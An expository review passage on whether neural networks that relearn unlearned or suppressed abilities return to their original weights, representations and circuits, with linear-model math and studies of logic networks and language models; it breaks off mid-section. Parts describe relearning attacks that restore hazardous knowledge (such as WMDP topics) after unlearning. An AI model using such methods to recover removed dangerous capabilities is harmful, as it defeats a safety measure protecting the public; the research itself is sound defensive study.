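# Whether Relearned Models Return to Their Original Weights and Representations

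## The question, the three checkpoints and what counts as a return

A neural network that loses an ability can often regain it with little further training. Developers sometimes cause the loss on purpose, for instance to remove private or dangerous knowledge from a language model, and sometimes by accident, when they train a model for one task and it stops performing another. Many researchers take the quick recovery as a sign that the ability never went away and the network had only stopped showing it. Whether they are right depends partly on whether the recovered network returns to its original internal state or settles in a different one that gives the same answers.

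A network's internal state includes its weights, representations and circuits. The weights are the numbers, often millions or billions, that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the network is in use. The network uses its weights and a given input to compute further numbers, called activations, layer by layer. A layer's representation of a set of inputs is the pattern of activations it produces on them. A circuit is the subset of components, such as attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between words), that carries out a particular task. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Unlearning is training meant to remove the influence of chosen data or knowledge. The forget set is the data to be removed, and the retain set is the data whose influence should survive.

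Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, give a harmless example. They worked with a version of the small language model Phi-1.5 that could answer questions about invented authors. One prompt began a list of the famous books of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, gave "Promise by the Seine" and broke off. The model supplied "Le Petit Sultan". Hu and colleagues then applied gradient ascent, which runs training backwards so that the model's error on the forget set rises, and the model completed the list with "Tensor Law". Finally they fine-tuned it briefly on questions and answers that mentioned only "Promise by the Seine". The old title came back. A saved copy of a model's weights is a checkpoint, and the example has three of them:

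| Checkpoint | Symbol | Stage | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | θ₀ | before unlearning | "Le Petit Sultan" |
| Suppressed model | θ_s | after unlearning | "Tensor Law" |
| Relearned model | θ_r | after brief further training | "Le Petit Sultan" |

The relearning data did not contain the missing title, so the last round of training cannot have taught it from scratch, and some trace of it must have survived in the suppressed model. Across their tests, Hu and colleagues recovered the missing keyword more than 70 per cent of the time when the unlearning had been light, and less often when it had gone on longer. The completions in the first and last rows are the same, but we cannot tell from them whether the weights are also the same.

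### Reverse fine-tuning

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, traces the idea that quick relearning shows a memory has survived to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus. In 1885, Ebbinghaus wrote about material that a person seems to have forgotten but relearns faster than the first time. Psychologists call the difference "savings".

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, applied the same reasoning to transformers, the networks behind today's language models. They used artificial tasks so that they would know exactly what a model could do before they fine-tuned it. In their main setup, a formal grammar, which is a set of probabilistic rewriting rules, generated long strings of the letters a, b and c. A transformer with about 3 million weights learned five tasks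 on these strings, including counting how often a given letter occurred. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned it for 10,000 iterations on counting b alone. In some versions, the fine-tuning strings always held exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the answer by counting the a's and adding one. After fine-tuning, the model's accuracy at counting a often collapsed.

They then trained the model to count a again, which they called reverse fine-tuning. How fast the skill returned depended on what the model could do at the outset. If counting b had been common in the first training, the model already had what they call a strongly relevant capability, one that solves the new task properly, and counting a came back within roughly 100 to 1,000 iterations. If only one example in a thousand had involved counting b, the model had just a weakly relevant capability, good for the shortcut, and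 counting a took about 3,000 iterations to return. A baseline model that had learned to count b but had never counted a needed about 4,500 iterations, and succeeded only at the larger of the two learning rates (the size of each training step).

In a second setup, Jain and colleagues built a model that could count a's without any training. They used Tracr, a library that compiles a hand-written program into the weights of a transformer. After fine-tuning on b, this model also recovered its original skill quickly, even at an extremely small learning rate, while the baseline needed a larger learning rate and more iterations.

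A third test used a model of 91 million weights that wrote children's stories. One fine-tuning recipe removed stories with a plot twist from the data and attached the instruction "Twist" to stories without one. Afterwards 12 per cent of the model's stories had a twist, the same share as for a control model whose initial training had included no such stories. Thirty iterations of training on twist stories raised the share to 56 per cent for the suppressed model and 31 per cent for the control. After 3,000 iterations the figures were 75 and 81 per cent, so the suppressed model no longer had an advantage.

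Based on results like these, Jain and colleagues argue that if a behaviour returns within a few steps, fine-tuning did not meaningfully alter the underlying capability but added a thin "wrapper" on top. They also found that deleting 5 to 15 neurons from a model fine-tuned at a small learning rate was enough to restore its ability to count a's. This is good evidence for a wrapper in the suppressed model. However, they tracked the relearned model through accuracy and loss, which don't measure how close it came to its original weights or representations.

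### What speed leaves open

For a formal version of their argument Jain and colleagues point to work on how fast models adapt to changed data, including that of Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*. The central result there is an upper limit on a model's expected error after T steps of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, when one averages the weights over those steps:

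expected error ≤ (‖θ_start − θ*‖² / c + cB²) / (2√T)

Here c sets the learning rate and B caps the size of the gradient. The term that matters is the distance from the starting point to θ*, which Le Priol and colleagues define as the solution *closest* to the start. In relearning, the start is the suppressed model, and the solutions are all the weight settings that perform the task, including the original model. So θ* is no further away than the original and may be much nearer. A small displacement from the original therefore makes fast relearning likely, but fast relearning shows only that some solution is near, and that solution need not be the original. The formula also assumes a convex loss, shaped like a single bowl, which transformers do not have.

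A model may relearn quickly even when little of its original processing survives. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on German and then switched them abruptly to French, to imitate children adopted abroad who lose their first language. Accuracy on German fell to 25.9 per cent, about what the system scored on shuffled audio. After retraining on German, these models reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than models that knew only French. Traces of German remained in the lowest four of the twelve encoder layers, with almost none above, and swapping the lowest layers with those of a French-only model reduced the advantage most. The advantage therefore came mainly from low-level sound processing, and the higher layers had to be built up again. A model may also relearn quickly because it can reconstruct an answer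 from related knowledge that was not suppressed.

### Same weights, same representations, same circuit

A relearned model can return to its original weights, its original representations or its original circuit. Returning to the original weights guarantees the other two, because a network with identical weights computes identical activations by identical steps. But a model can recover its original representations or circuit with different weights, as a very small network is enough to show.

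A network with one input x, one hidden unit with activation h = w₁x, and output y = w₂h computes 6x when w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, and also when w₁ = 6 and w₂ = 1. The two versions behave the same on every input, but their weights and representations differ. For x = 1, the hidden unit has the value 2 in the first version and 6 in the second. The circuit is essentially the same, since the hidden unit plays the same role in both. If the network had a second input that was zero throughout the data, the weight on that input could take any value without changing any activation on that data. A relearned network could then fully recover the original representation and circuit without recovering the original weights.

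*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works this out for two-layer linear networks of any size. If W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of the two layers and Q is any invertible matrix, then QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹ compute the same function as the original pair, but with different hidden activations. The task constrains these activations so little that one network in the paper solved its task perfectly while its hidden representations of the items formed the outline of an elephant.

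They also found that it has a limit, because among solutions with the smallest possible weights, the pattern of similarities between inputs in the hidden layer is unique and follows from the data alone. Two such networks will have the same pattern even if they share no history. This makes any representational match harder to interpret, since a relearned model might resemble the original simply because the task requires that pattern. The choice of measure also matters. Rotating all the activations of a layer changes each unit's value but not the similarities between inputs, so a return could register on a measure of those similarities but not on a unit-by-unit comparison.

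Networks can share a representation and still use different circuits. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, so that sums wrap round at 59 as a clock wraps round at 12. Their networks usually began by placing the numbers on a circle. Some then added the two angles, a method the paper calls the Clock algorithm. Others used the Pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two points and works out which slice of the circle it falls in. The Pizza network's score for the right answer carries an extra factor of |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, where a and b are the two numbers and w is the spacing on the circle, so the score is weaker when the numbers lie on opposite sides. The two networks they examined most closely shared a task and an early representation but differed slightly in design, because the Pizza network had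 its attention mechanism held constant.

Whether these count as different circuits depends on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) analyzes neurons from both kinds of network and concludes that, despite low-level differences, both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a classical method for reconstructing a number from its remainders. A relearned model could likewise carry out the old algorithm with new components or use the old components in a new way, so a claim that "the circuit came back" needs to specify whether the algorithm or the components returned.

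Even the premise that behaviour has fully returned may be wrong. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) warns that two models may agree on test inputs only because the inputs are easy, and that they could disagree on unusual ones.

### Displacement and recovery

For weights, the question has an exact form. One can list all the weights of a checkpoint as a single long vector and subtract one checkpoint from another. This works because the three checkpoints descend from one another, so that a given weight has the same place in each. Two networks trained separately offer no such match, as the order of their neurons is arbitrary. The definitions are:

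- The displacement, d = θ_s − θ₀, is the change that suppression made.
- The recovery vector, r = θ_r − θ_s, is the change that relearning made.
- The residual, d + r = θ_r − θ₀, is what still separates the relearned model from the original.

A full return means r = −d, which leaves a residual of zero. Real experiments almost never come out so clean, and two numbers describe how near they get. The cosine between r and −d measures direction: it is 1 if relearning heads straight back, 0 if it moves at right angles to the way back, and −1 if it carries on in the direction of suppression. The fraction of displacement undone, −(r·d)/|d|², measures how far along the way back the model gets, whatever it does sideways. The fraction equals the cosine multiplied by |r|/|d|. With only two weights and a displacement of (10, 0), some possible outcomes are:

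| Recovery vector | Cosine with −d | Fraction undone | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−10, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (−2, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 8 |
| (−10, 10) | 0.71 | 1 | 10 |
| (0, 10) | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

In the third row, relearning has undone the whole displacement, yet the model is as far from its original weights as it was when suppressed, so neither number is enough alone. Interpreting a cosine also depends on the size of the model. In a space of a billion dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine within 0.0001 of zero, so a value of 0.1 would be well above chance but still far from a return.

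The term "recovery vector" comes from *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), which also uses a "parallel fraction", the share of the recovery vector's length that lies along the line of erasure. Because the parallel fraction is a ratio of lengths, it has no sign. A model that moved further from its starting point along that line would score 1, the same as one that moved directly back, whereas its cosine would be −1.

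A relearned model could fully recover its original behaviour even if the fraction undone is low. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) tested models at points along a straight line between the weights of an original model and those of its unlearned version. Forgetting appeared only once the weights had moved past a threshold. If the way back is similar, a suppressed model just beyond the threshold needs to undo only the last stretch of its displacement to behave like the original. The threshold also depends on the test. The overlap between the model's wording and the forgotten text fell earlier along the line than the measures of deeper forgetting did.

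### Two controls

Comparing θ_r with θ₀ alone is not quite fair, because the relearning data have their own effects on the model. A control for this is to train the original model on the same data. The original model has nothing to relearn, so any change in its weights or activations comes from the data. If the relearned model ends up in the same place as this control, its residual difference from θ₀ is not due to suppression.

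*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) has a behavioural version of this control. It studies models drilled on repeated solutions, whose reasoning broke down after further instruction training. Models that had trained on the solutions only once did not break down after the same instruction training. When one of these was trained on the mathematics data meant to repair the drilled models, its accuracy stayed between 94.2 and 95.2 per cent. The paper treats that accuracy as the ceiling and measures recovery as the share of the gap to it that a drilled model closed.

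The other control is a model that never had the capability, given the same relearning data. In unlearning research this is usually a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. It separates relearning from learning for the first time, and unlearned models can regain the capability either more or less readily than this control acquires it. In *UNO* (2025), image generators unlearned a class of pictures and were then trained on it again. After 50 updates on handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced fewer pictures of the forgotten class than the retrained control did, whereas on celebrity faces every one produced more.

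The control must otherwise closely match the model that forgot, or the effects of mere familiarity could be mistaken for memory. Zhou took unusual care over this, using invented facts in a model with 1.5 billion weights. One version of the model learned that "Myrorak's element is zoridium". A control version was trained on sentences that mentioned Myrorak and zoridium separately, and a third learned a wrong element for Myrorak. All three were then trained on other facts until the first had partly forgotten the answer. The first version relearned the fact with about 18 per cent fewer updates than the control version needed to learn it for the first time, while the version that had learned the wrong answer had no detectable advantage. The savings therefore came from having learned the fact itself. However, the forgetting was only partial, and Zhou states that the results do not locate the memory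 in weights or activations.

Two models whose outputs match before relearning can still relearn at different speeds. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model on English and Korean, then trained it to imitate, almost perfectly, a model trained only on English. When both were given Korean text, the imitator still learned the language much faster than the model it imitated. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) extends the comparison to activations inside the network, using those of the retrained model as the standard for what a layer should look like once the data have truly gone.

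This second control shows whether a never-trained model that learns the task arrives at the same pattern of similarities in its representations as θ₀, which comparison with the original model cannot show. Braun and colleagues' result on small-weight solutions means that it may. If it does, finding that pattern in the relearned model is not evidence of a return. The control is harder to use for weights, because a network trained from scratch has its own arbitrary order of neurons and its movement has no meaningful cosine with −d. A control that shares the original's early training and branches off before the capability appears avoids most of this difficulty.

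## A linear model in which the answer can be calculated

Researchers can calculate in advance where relearning will end for a linear model, whereas for most networks they have to run it and compare checkpoints. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results, so its output for an input x is w·x, where w is the list of weights. If the model has more weights than training examples, infinitely many weight settings fit the examples perfectly, and many of them differ from the original.

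### Where gradient descent ends

Suppose that the original weights w₀ fit all the relearning data, and that suppression has changed them to w_s. Gradient descent then retrains the model by repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the squared error. For a single example with input x and target y, each step changes the weights by

η(y − w·x)x

where η is the learning rate. The bracket holds the current error, which is a single number, so the step always points forwards or backwards along x. With several examples, each step is a sum of multiples of their inputs. The set of all such sums is the span of the inputs, and no amount of training can move the weights in a direction outside it. If the learning rate is small enough for training to settle, the relearned weights are

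w_r = w_s + P(w₀ − w_s)

Here P is the projection onto the span, which keeps the part of a vector within the span and discards the part at right angles to it. The discarded part has no effect on the model's outputs for the relearning data, because its product with every input is zero. Adding the part within the span is therefore enough to correct all the errors, and training stops there.

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) put the result another way in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*. Among all the weight settings that fit the data, gradient descent reaches the one closest to its starting point. Relearning starts from the suppressed model, so it reaches the solution closest to that model.

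For a displacement d, the recovery vector is −Pd and the residual is d − Pd. The residual is the part of the displacement outside the span, which relearning never undoes. The fraction undone is |Pd|²/|d|², and the cosine between the recovery vector and −d is the square root of that fraction, so in this model either can be calculated from the other. Relearning cannot take the weights further from the original. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) prove this for models that learn a series of tasks with a common solution, in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* Each new task brings the weights closer to that solution or leaves the distance unchanged.

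### Two worked examples

Take a model with three weights, w₀ = (2, 1, 0), and a single relearning example with input x = (1, 1, 0) and target 3. The original model gets it right, since 2 + 1 = 3.

Suppose suppression moved the weights along x to (0.5, −0.5, 0), so the output on x is now 0. Relearning can move the weights only along x, so it reverses that change. It adds 1.5 to each of the first two weights and restores (2, 1, 0).

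Now suppose suppression moved the weights to (0, 0, 1) instead. The output on x is again 0, and relearning again adds 1.5 to the first two weights. This time it stops at (1.5, 1.5, 1). The output is 3, as it should be, but the weights are not the original ones. Relearning has undone 75 per cent of the displacement, with a cosine of 0.87, and has halved the distance to w₀ from 2.45 to 1.22. Other inputs reveal the difference:

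| Input | Original (2, 1, 0) | Suppressed (0, 0, 1) | Relearned (1.5, 1.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0), used for relearning | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The inputs in the second and third rows overlap with x, and the model improves on both without being trained on them. The input (0, 0, 1) does not overlap with x. The original model gave 0 for it, but the relearned model gives 1, and further training on x would not change that.

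The two suppressed models relearn at exactly the same speed because both start with an error of 3 and each step shrinks the error by the same factor. The equations in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2018) show that in any linear model, the errors during training depend only on the inputs, the learning rate and the starting errors. A blank model, with weights (0, 0, 0), would learn the example just as fast, so we can't tell from the speed here whether the weights return or whether the model ever knew the answer.

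The blank model would end at (1.5, 1.5, 0), which is 0.71 from w₀. That is closer than the relearned model gets when it starts from (0, 0, 1), even though the blank model was never trained on the task. A short distance to the original weights is therefore weak evidence of memory unless a never-trained control ends up further away. The original model has no error to correct on the same example, so its weights would not change, and suppression accounts for all of the relearned model's remaining distance from w₀.

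### Overlap between suppression and relearning

Whether the weights return depends on how much the directions in which suppression moved them overlap with the relearning data. With some suppression methods, the overlap is nearly complete. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, show that gradient ascent in a linear model changes the weights only within the span of the forget set's inputs. If the original model fitted the forget set closely, relearning the whole set would undo the unlearning almost completely, however far the weights had moved. Relearning only a subset would undo only the part of the change that lies within the span of that subset's inputs.

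Fine-tuning on a different task moves the weights within the span of that task's inputs. Retraining on the old task then reverses the change only as far as the two spans overlap. The same limit applies to repairs made with the retain set. According to *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026), a linear model that trains on all its retained data after unlearning can give the same outputs on those data as a model retrained from scratch. The two may still differ on nearby inputs, by an amount that depends on how much of the input lies in the span of the forgotten examples.

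Repeatedly training a model on several tasks in turn brings it closer to a common solution, but its behaviour can recover long before its weights do. Evron and colleagues consider a model with D weights trained on T tasks in a fixed cycle, for k rounds of training in total. They prove that its average error on the tasks is at most T² times the smaller of 1/√k and D/k, whatever the data. The weights, however, can approach the common solution arbitrarily slowly. This happens when the tasks are so similar that a large change in the weights makes little difference to the errors.

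### Relearning part of a damaged memory

Researchers studied partial relearning in neural networks long before unlearning became a field. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) gave each connection in a small network a slow weight for long-term knowledge and a fast weight that decayed towards zero. The network used the sum of the two. It had 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units, and it learned 100 random pairings of binary patterns perfectly. Hinton and Plaut then taught it five new pairings, which "blurred" the old ones, and retrained it on a subset of the old ones. Early in retraining, the old pairings outside the subset improved nearly as much as those in it, even when the subset contained only 10 of the 100.

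Hinton and Plaut explained this as the weights moving back towards their earlier values. Knowledge of each pairing is spread over many connections, so retraining on a few pairings pushes all the weights in that direction. The fast weights come to cancel the changes in the slow weights, and once the fast weights decay, the newer knowledge reappears. Hinton and Plaut supported this account with output errors and a geometric argument, but did not report how close the weights came to their old values.

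They also calculated the size of the effect at the start of retraining, for a linear network without hidden units whose weights have suffered random noise. The benefit to one association from retraining another depends on the angle between the directions in which the two would move the weights. For random inputs made of zeros and ones, the cosine of that angle averages 0.25. The small benefits from many retrained associations add up. If the network retrains on 50 of 100 associations, the expected improvement on one of the others, relative to a retrained one, is

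(50 × 0.25) / (1 + 49 × 0.25) ≈ 0.94

The benefit shrinks as retraining continues, because the network gradually corrects the part of the damage that the retrained examples can reach.

Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, proved that some of the benefit lasts when relearning runs to completion. In their setup, a linear network learns two sets of associations, random noise in the weights damages both, and the network relearns only one set. They call any improvement on the other set free-lunch learning. This improvement is more likely than not whenever the network has at least as many weights as associations. Its probability is 0.68 with two weights and one association in each set, and it approaches 1 as the network and both sets grow in proportion.

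The benefit depends on the network having known both sets of associations before. Because the associations are random, this differs from ordinary generalization, in which learning one set of examples teaches another that follows the same rule. Stone and Jupp give the example that relearning to ride a unicycle could improve a person's forgotten French if the same neurons stored both. In an earlier experiment, people who had learned and partly forgotten the letter positions on a scrambled keyboard relearned some of them and also recovered others. Not all studies of human memory find such an effect.

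The size of the free lunch follows from the projection formula. If a network with n weights relearns n₂ associations, the span has n₂ dimensions, and relearning undoes on average a fraction n₂/n of the squared length of a random displacement. Stone and Jupp's formula for the expected improvement on the other set, as a fraction of its error after the damage, is also n₂/n. With 90 relearned associations, this fraction is 0.9 for a network with 100 weights and 0.09 for one with 1,000. So after random damage, performance on material left out of relearning indicates how far the weights have returned.

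The same formula suggests that random damage is a poor model of suppression in large networks. A linear model with a billion weights that relearned a thousand examples would undo about a millionth of a random displacement. If brief retraining restores much more than it directly teaches, the displacement probably lies mostly in directions that training on the relearning data can change.

The kind of damage matters as well as its size. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, replaced the random noise with a uniform shrinking of all the weights towards zero. On average, relearning one set of associations then worsened performance on the other set, even though the weights moved closer to the original. For example, suppose the original weights are w₀ = (0, 2) and shrinking halves them to (0, 1). The output for the input (1, 0) is still 0, as it was originally. Relearning the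 original output of 2 for the input (1, 1) changes the weights to (0.5, 1.5). Their distance from w₀ falls from 1 to 0.71, but the output for (1, 0) is now 0.5, which is wrong. This happens because relearning divides the correction between both weights, whereas the second weight alone produced the original output for (1, 1).

### What changes in a deep network

In a linear model, the direction of each step depends only on the inputs, but in a deep network it also depends on the current weights, so the directions in which relearning can move the weights change during training. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove a weaker version of the result for networks whose outputs respond to small weight changes in a sufficiently stable way around the starting point. In that case, gradient descent reaches a solution whose distance from the start is at most a fixed multiple of the distance to the nearest solution.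 *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) derives an upper limit on how far a fine-tuned model can depart from its linear approximation. When the departure is small, the projection formula should hold approximately, with the gradients of the outputs in place of the inputs. These gradients can overlap even for examples that look unrelated, which may help explain why Kodama and colleagues saw trained networks recover erased features after fine-tuning on unrelated data.

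A linear model that matches the original on every input must have the original weights. The earlier two-layer example showed that this does not hold for networks with hidden layers.

Most language models are trained with adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight according to the size of its past gradients. Suppose the original weights are (1, 2), suppression has set them to (0, 0), and the relearning input is (1, 2) with target 5. Gradient descent moves the second weight twice as fast as the first and restores the original weights exactly. Adam moves both at the same rate and stops near (1.67, 1.67), which also gives 5. Gunasekar and colleagues show that with some other optimizers, even the learning rate can affect which solution the model reaches.

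Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, removes the guarantee that the part outside the span stays unchanged. In the example that began from (0, 0, 1), long training with a little weight decay would end near (1.5, 1.5, 0), as it does for the blank model. This would return the third weight to its original value only because that value happened to be zero. If suppression had left a useful value in that weight, weight decay would have erased it.

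The projection formula also describes training that runs to completion, whereas relearning experiments are often brief. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, estimate what happens in the meantime, using a linear approximation of a language model's activations. After T steps, the share of the change recovered along a given direction is about

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

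where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction and c is a constant. If relearning has recovered 95 per cent of the change along one direction, it has recovered only about 3 per cent along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. In the 8-billion-weight model Llama-3.1-8B, Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern: unlearning mostly changed the high-variance directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of the change there but much less elsewhere. They then designed an unlearning method that targets the low-variance directions. Added to the most robust existing method in their cybersecurity test, it lowered accuracy after relearning from 37.2 to 31.6 per cent, compared with 57.6 per cent for the original model.

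## Small logic networks and a language model: whether recovery retraces the erasure

The projection formula is no longer exact for networks with hidden layers. The easiest of these networks to examine are tiny ones that learn logical formulas, because their weights show which parts of a formula they encode. Kodama and colleagues erased parts of the formula from such networks and then trained them further. They concluded that recovery tends to restore the original encoding, but their measurements don't establish how fully it does so.

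### Reading a clause in the weights

Each network receives a list of variables, coded 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes whether a formula holds. The formula joins clauses with "or", as in "(x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₅ and x₆ and x₇ and x₈)". It holds if at least one clause has all its variables true. Kodama and colleagues treat each clause as a stand-in for a concept that a larger model might have learned.

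In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) worked out how these networks store a clause. A single neuron can compute "x₁ and x₂" as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 if both variables are 1, and 0 otherwise. Trained networks learn a looser version of this and spread each clause over several neurons. In one network with 16 hidden neurons and eight two-variable clauses, six neurons had positive weights for the clause "x₃ and x₁₁". One of those six also responded to three other clauses.

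The second layer adds up the activity of the hidden neurons. Positive neurons raise the output when they detect a clause. Negative neurons lower it when variables from different clauses are true together, which would otherwise cause false alarms. In the positive neurons of this network, the weights on the two variables of a clause were nearly identical. Patterns like this are so regular that, given enough training data, Adler and colleagues could almost always reconstruct a formula of two-variable clauses from the first-layer weights alone.

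### Erasing a clause and bringing it back

Kodama and colleagues used formulas with four to eight clauses of four to eight variables each, in 13 configurations, and erased one or two target clauses. They tuned three methods so that the network stopped detecting the target while still detecting the other clauses, which they call control clauses.

Seventy steps of gradient ascent raised the network's error on the target clause. The task-vector method trained a copy of the network to detect the target more strongly, then subtracted the resulting weight change from the original weights. Distillation trained a new network, called the student, from random starting weights to imitate the original on data without the target.

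They then trained each network for up to 60 epochs, at a learning rate 25 times smaller than that of gradient ascent. The data covered the target clause alone, the control clauses alone, or all the clauses. A clause counted as recovered once the network detected 80 per cent of the inputs that satisfied it. For formulas whose clauses had no variables in common, the median recovery times in epochs, among the runs that succeeded, were:

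| Erasure method | Target data only | Control data only | Full dataset | Cosine distance, positive / negative neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 (54% of runs failed) | 9 | 0.000 / 0.002 |
| Task vector | 10 | 14 (17% failed) | 10 | 0.004 / 0.017 |
| Distillation | 17 | all runs failed | all runs failed | 1.013 / 0.989 |

The last column compares the erased network with the original, before any recovery. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two weight vectors, so 0 means they point in the same direction and 1 means they are at right angles. Even the 0.017 for the task vector corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees.

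The student often recovered the clause after training on data that never included it. Recovery was easier still when clauses shared variables. The failure rate then fell to 17 per cent after gradient ascent and to zero after task-vector erasure, where the median recovery time was 6 epochs. When trained on control data, the student recovered the clause in only 6 per cent of runs, at the very end of training.

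Networks close to their original weights thus recovered more readily than the student, and weight distance also helps predict recovery in image classifiers. But distance does not fully explain recovery here. Recovery from control data was slower and failed more often after gradient ascent than after the task vector, even though gradient ascent left the weights slightly closer to the original.

The student started from new random weights, so it would probably be just as far from the original, at a distance of about 1, if it had learned the whole formula. Its distance therefore doesn't show that it lacks the clause. The student is more useful as a baseline that never had the capability. On target data it needed 17 epochs, against 7 and 10 for the networks that had once known the clause, a modest difference. The control data separate the student from those networks much better, which is the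 strongest evidence in the experiment that the other two methods left knowledge behind.

The student's failure on the full dataset is more puzzling, since that dataset includes the target clause. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the way the student encodes the other clauses makes it hard to add another. The recovery criterion may also contribute, because it counts correct detections and ignores false positives. If all the training examples satisfy the target clause, a network can pass the test by answering "true" to almost everything. False examples in the full dataset would penalize that shortcut. Kodama and colleagues measured false-positive rates but did not include them in the recovery results. The shortcut might also explain some of the recovery from control data, although it did not help the student there.

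### The parallel fraction

Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations for recovery from unrelated data. Erasure might be so shallow that almost any small change to the weights undoes it. Alternatively, the clauses might share features, so training on some clauses pulls the weights for the others back to where they were.

To distinguish reversal from random changes, the researchers grouped the weights that connect one neuron to the variables of one clause into a vector of four to eight numbers. For each vector, they calculated the parallel fraction, which is the absolute value of the cosine between the displacement d and the recovery vector r. This value should be low for random changes and high for reversal.

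After task-vector erasure, the averages ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 across both types of neuron, both types of clause and all three kinds of data. After gradient ascent, they ranged from 0.85 to 1.00 for target clauses but fell as low as 0.71 for control clauses. Kodama and colleagues take this as evidence for directed reversal.

A high parallel fraction is compatible with very different outcomes, however. Suppose that a neuron's four weights for a clause were originally (2, 2, 2, 2) and that erasure reduced them to (1, 1, 1, 1). Three possible results of further training are:

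| Weights after further training | Parallel fraction | Fraction of displacement undone | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1) | 1 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 1 | −0.1 | 2.2 |

All three networks have a perfect parallel fraction, even though the first has returned, the second has barely started to return and the third has moved further away. Cosine distance has a similar weakness. It is 0 between (2, 2, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 1, 1), even though the weights have halved.

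Chance alone also produces cosines of larger average size when there are few dimensions. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a paper about search systems, gives the density of the cosine z between two random vectors in m dimensions as proportional to (1 − z²)^((m − 3)/2). The average size of z is therefore about 0.42 in four dimensions and 0.29 in eight. Over the 13 configurations it averages about 0.36, so even 0.71 is roughly twice what random movement would give. Kodama and colleagues are therefore right that purely random drift is a poor explanation.

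But gradient descent would not move a clause's weights independently. Each training example changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the neuron's error signal times the input value. When an example satisfies the target clause, all the clause's variables are 1, so all its weights in a given neuron change by the same amount. Gradient ascent and relearning on such examples therefore both shift the weights together. Both d and r then lie along the line (1, 1, 1, 1), and the parallel fraction is 1 whether the network moves back or further away. The measured values for target clauses after relearning on target data are consistent with this, all falling between 0.99 and 1.00.

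In the control data, the target clause's variables are true only incidentally. If each is true about equally often, their weights still shift together on average. This would also explain why control clauses score highly even though the experiment was not designed to erase them. A realistic chance level may therefore be close to 1, and the size and sign of the common shift would be the informative measure.

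The paper gives only indirect evidence of the sign of the movement. Since the networks detect the target clause again, the relevant weights in the positive neurons probably moved back on average. But changes in the biases or the second-layer weights, which the parallel fraction leaves out, can also restore behaviour. The networks never stopped detecting the control clauses, so their behaviour on those clauses is weak evidence of which way the weights moved.

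Readers also cannot calculate the residual, because the paper gives no lengths for the displacements. It reports only that the recovery vectors had average lengths of 0.11 to 0.20 after task-vector erasure and 0.05 to 0.16 after gradient ascent. The networks may have returned almost completely or stopped after a small fraction of the way.

Xiao and colleagues avoid both problems in their study of activations by measuring the share of the change recovered along each direction. This share has a sign and shows how much of the change remains. Computing the same ratio for each clause's weights would answer most of the questions that the parallel fraction leaves open.

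### Directions in a language model

*Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports signed cosines for a much larger network, the chat model Zephyr-7B-beta, which has about seven billion weights. The researchers used unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge covered by WMDP, a benchmark of questions on subjects such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. They then investigated why the knowledge came back when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary tasks, such as solving school mathematics problems or sorting news articles by subject.

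They compared two unlearning methods. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the text in the forget set as an example of what the model should not produce. Invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), their own method, adds a penalty to an existing unlearning method, here NPO. They calculate the penalty on an unrelated dataset of mathematics problems, and it is large if scaling the model's outputs up or down would noticeably change its error. The penalty is meant to make the forgetting survive later fine-tuning.

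Their analysis uses three weight changes:

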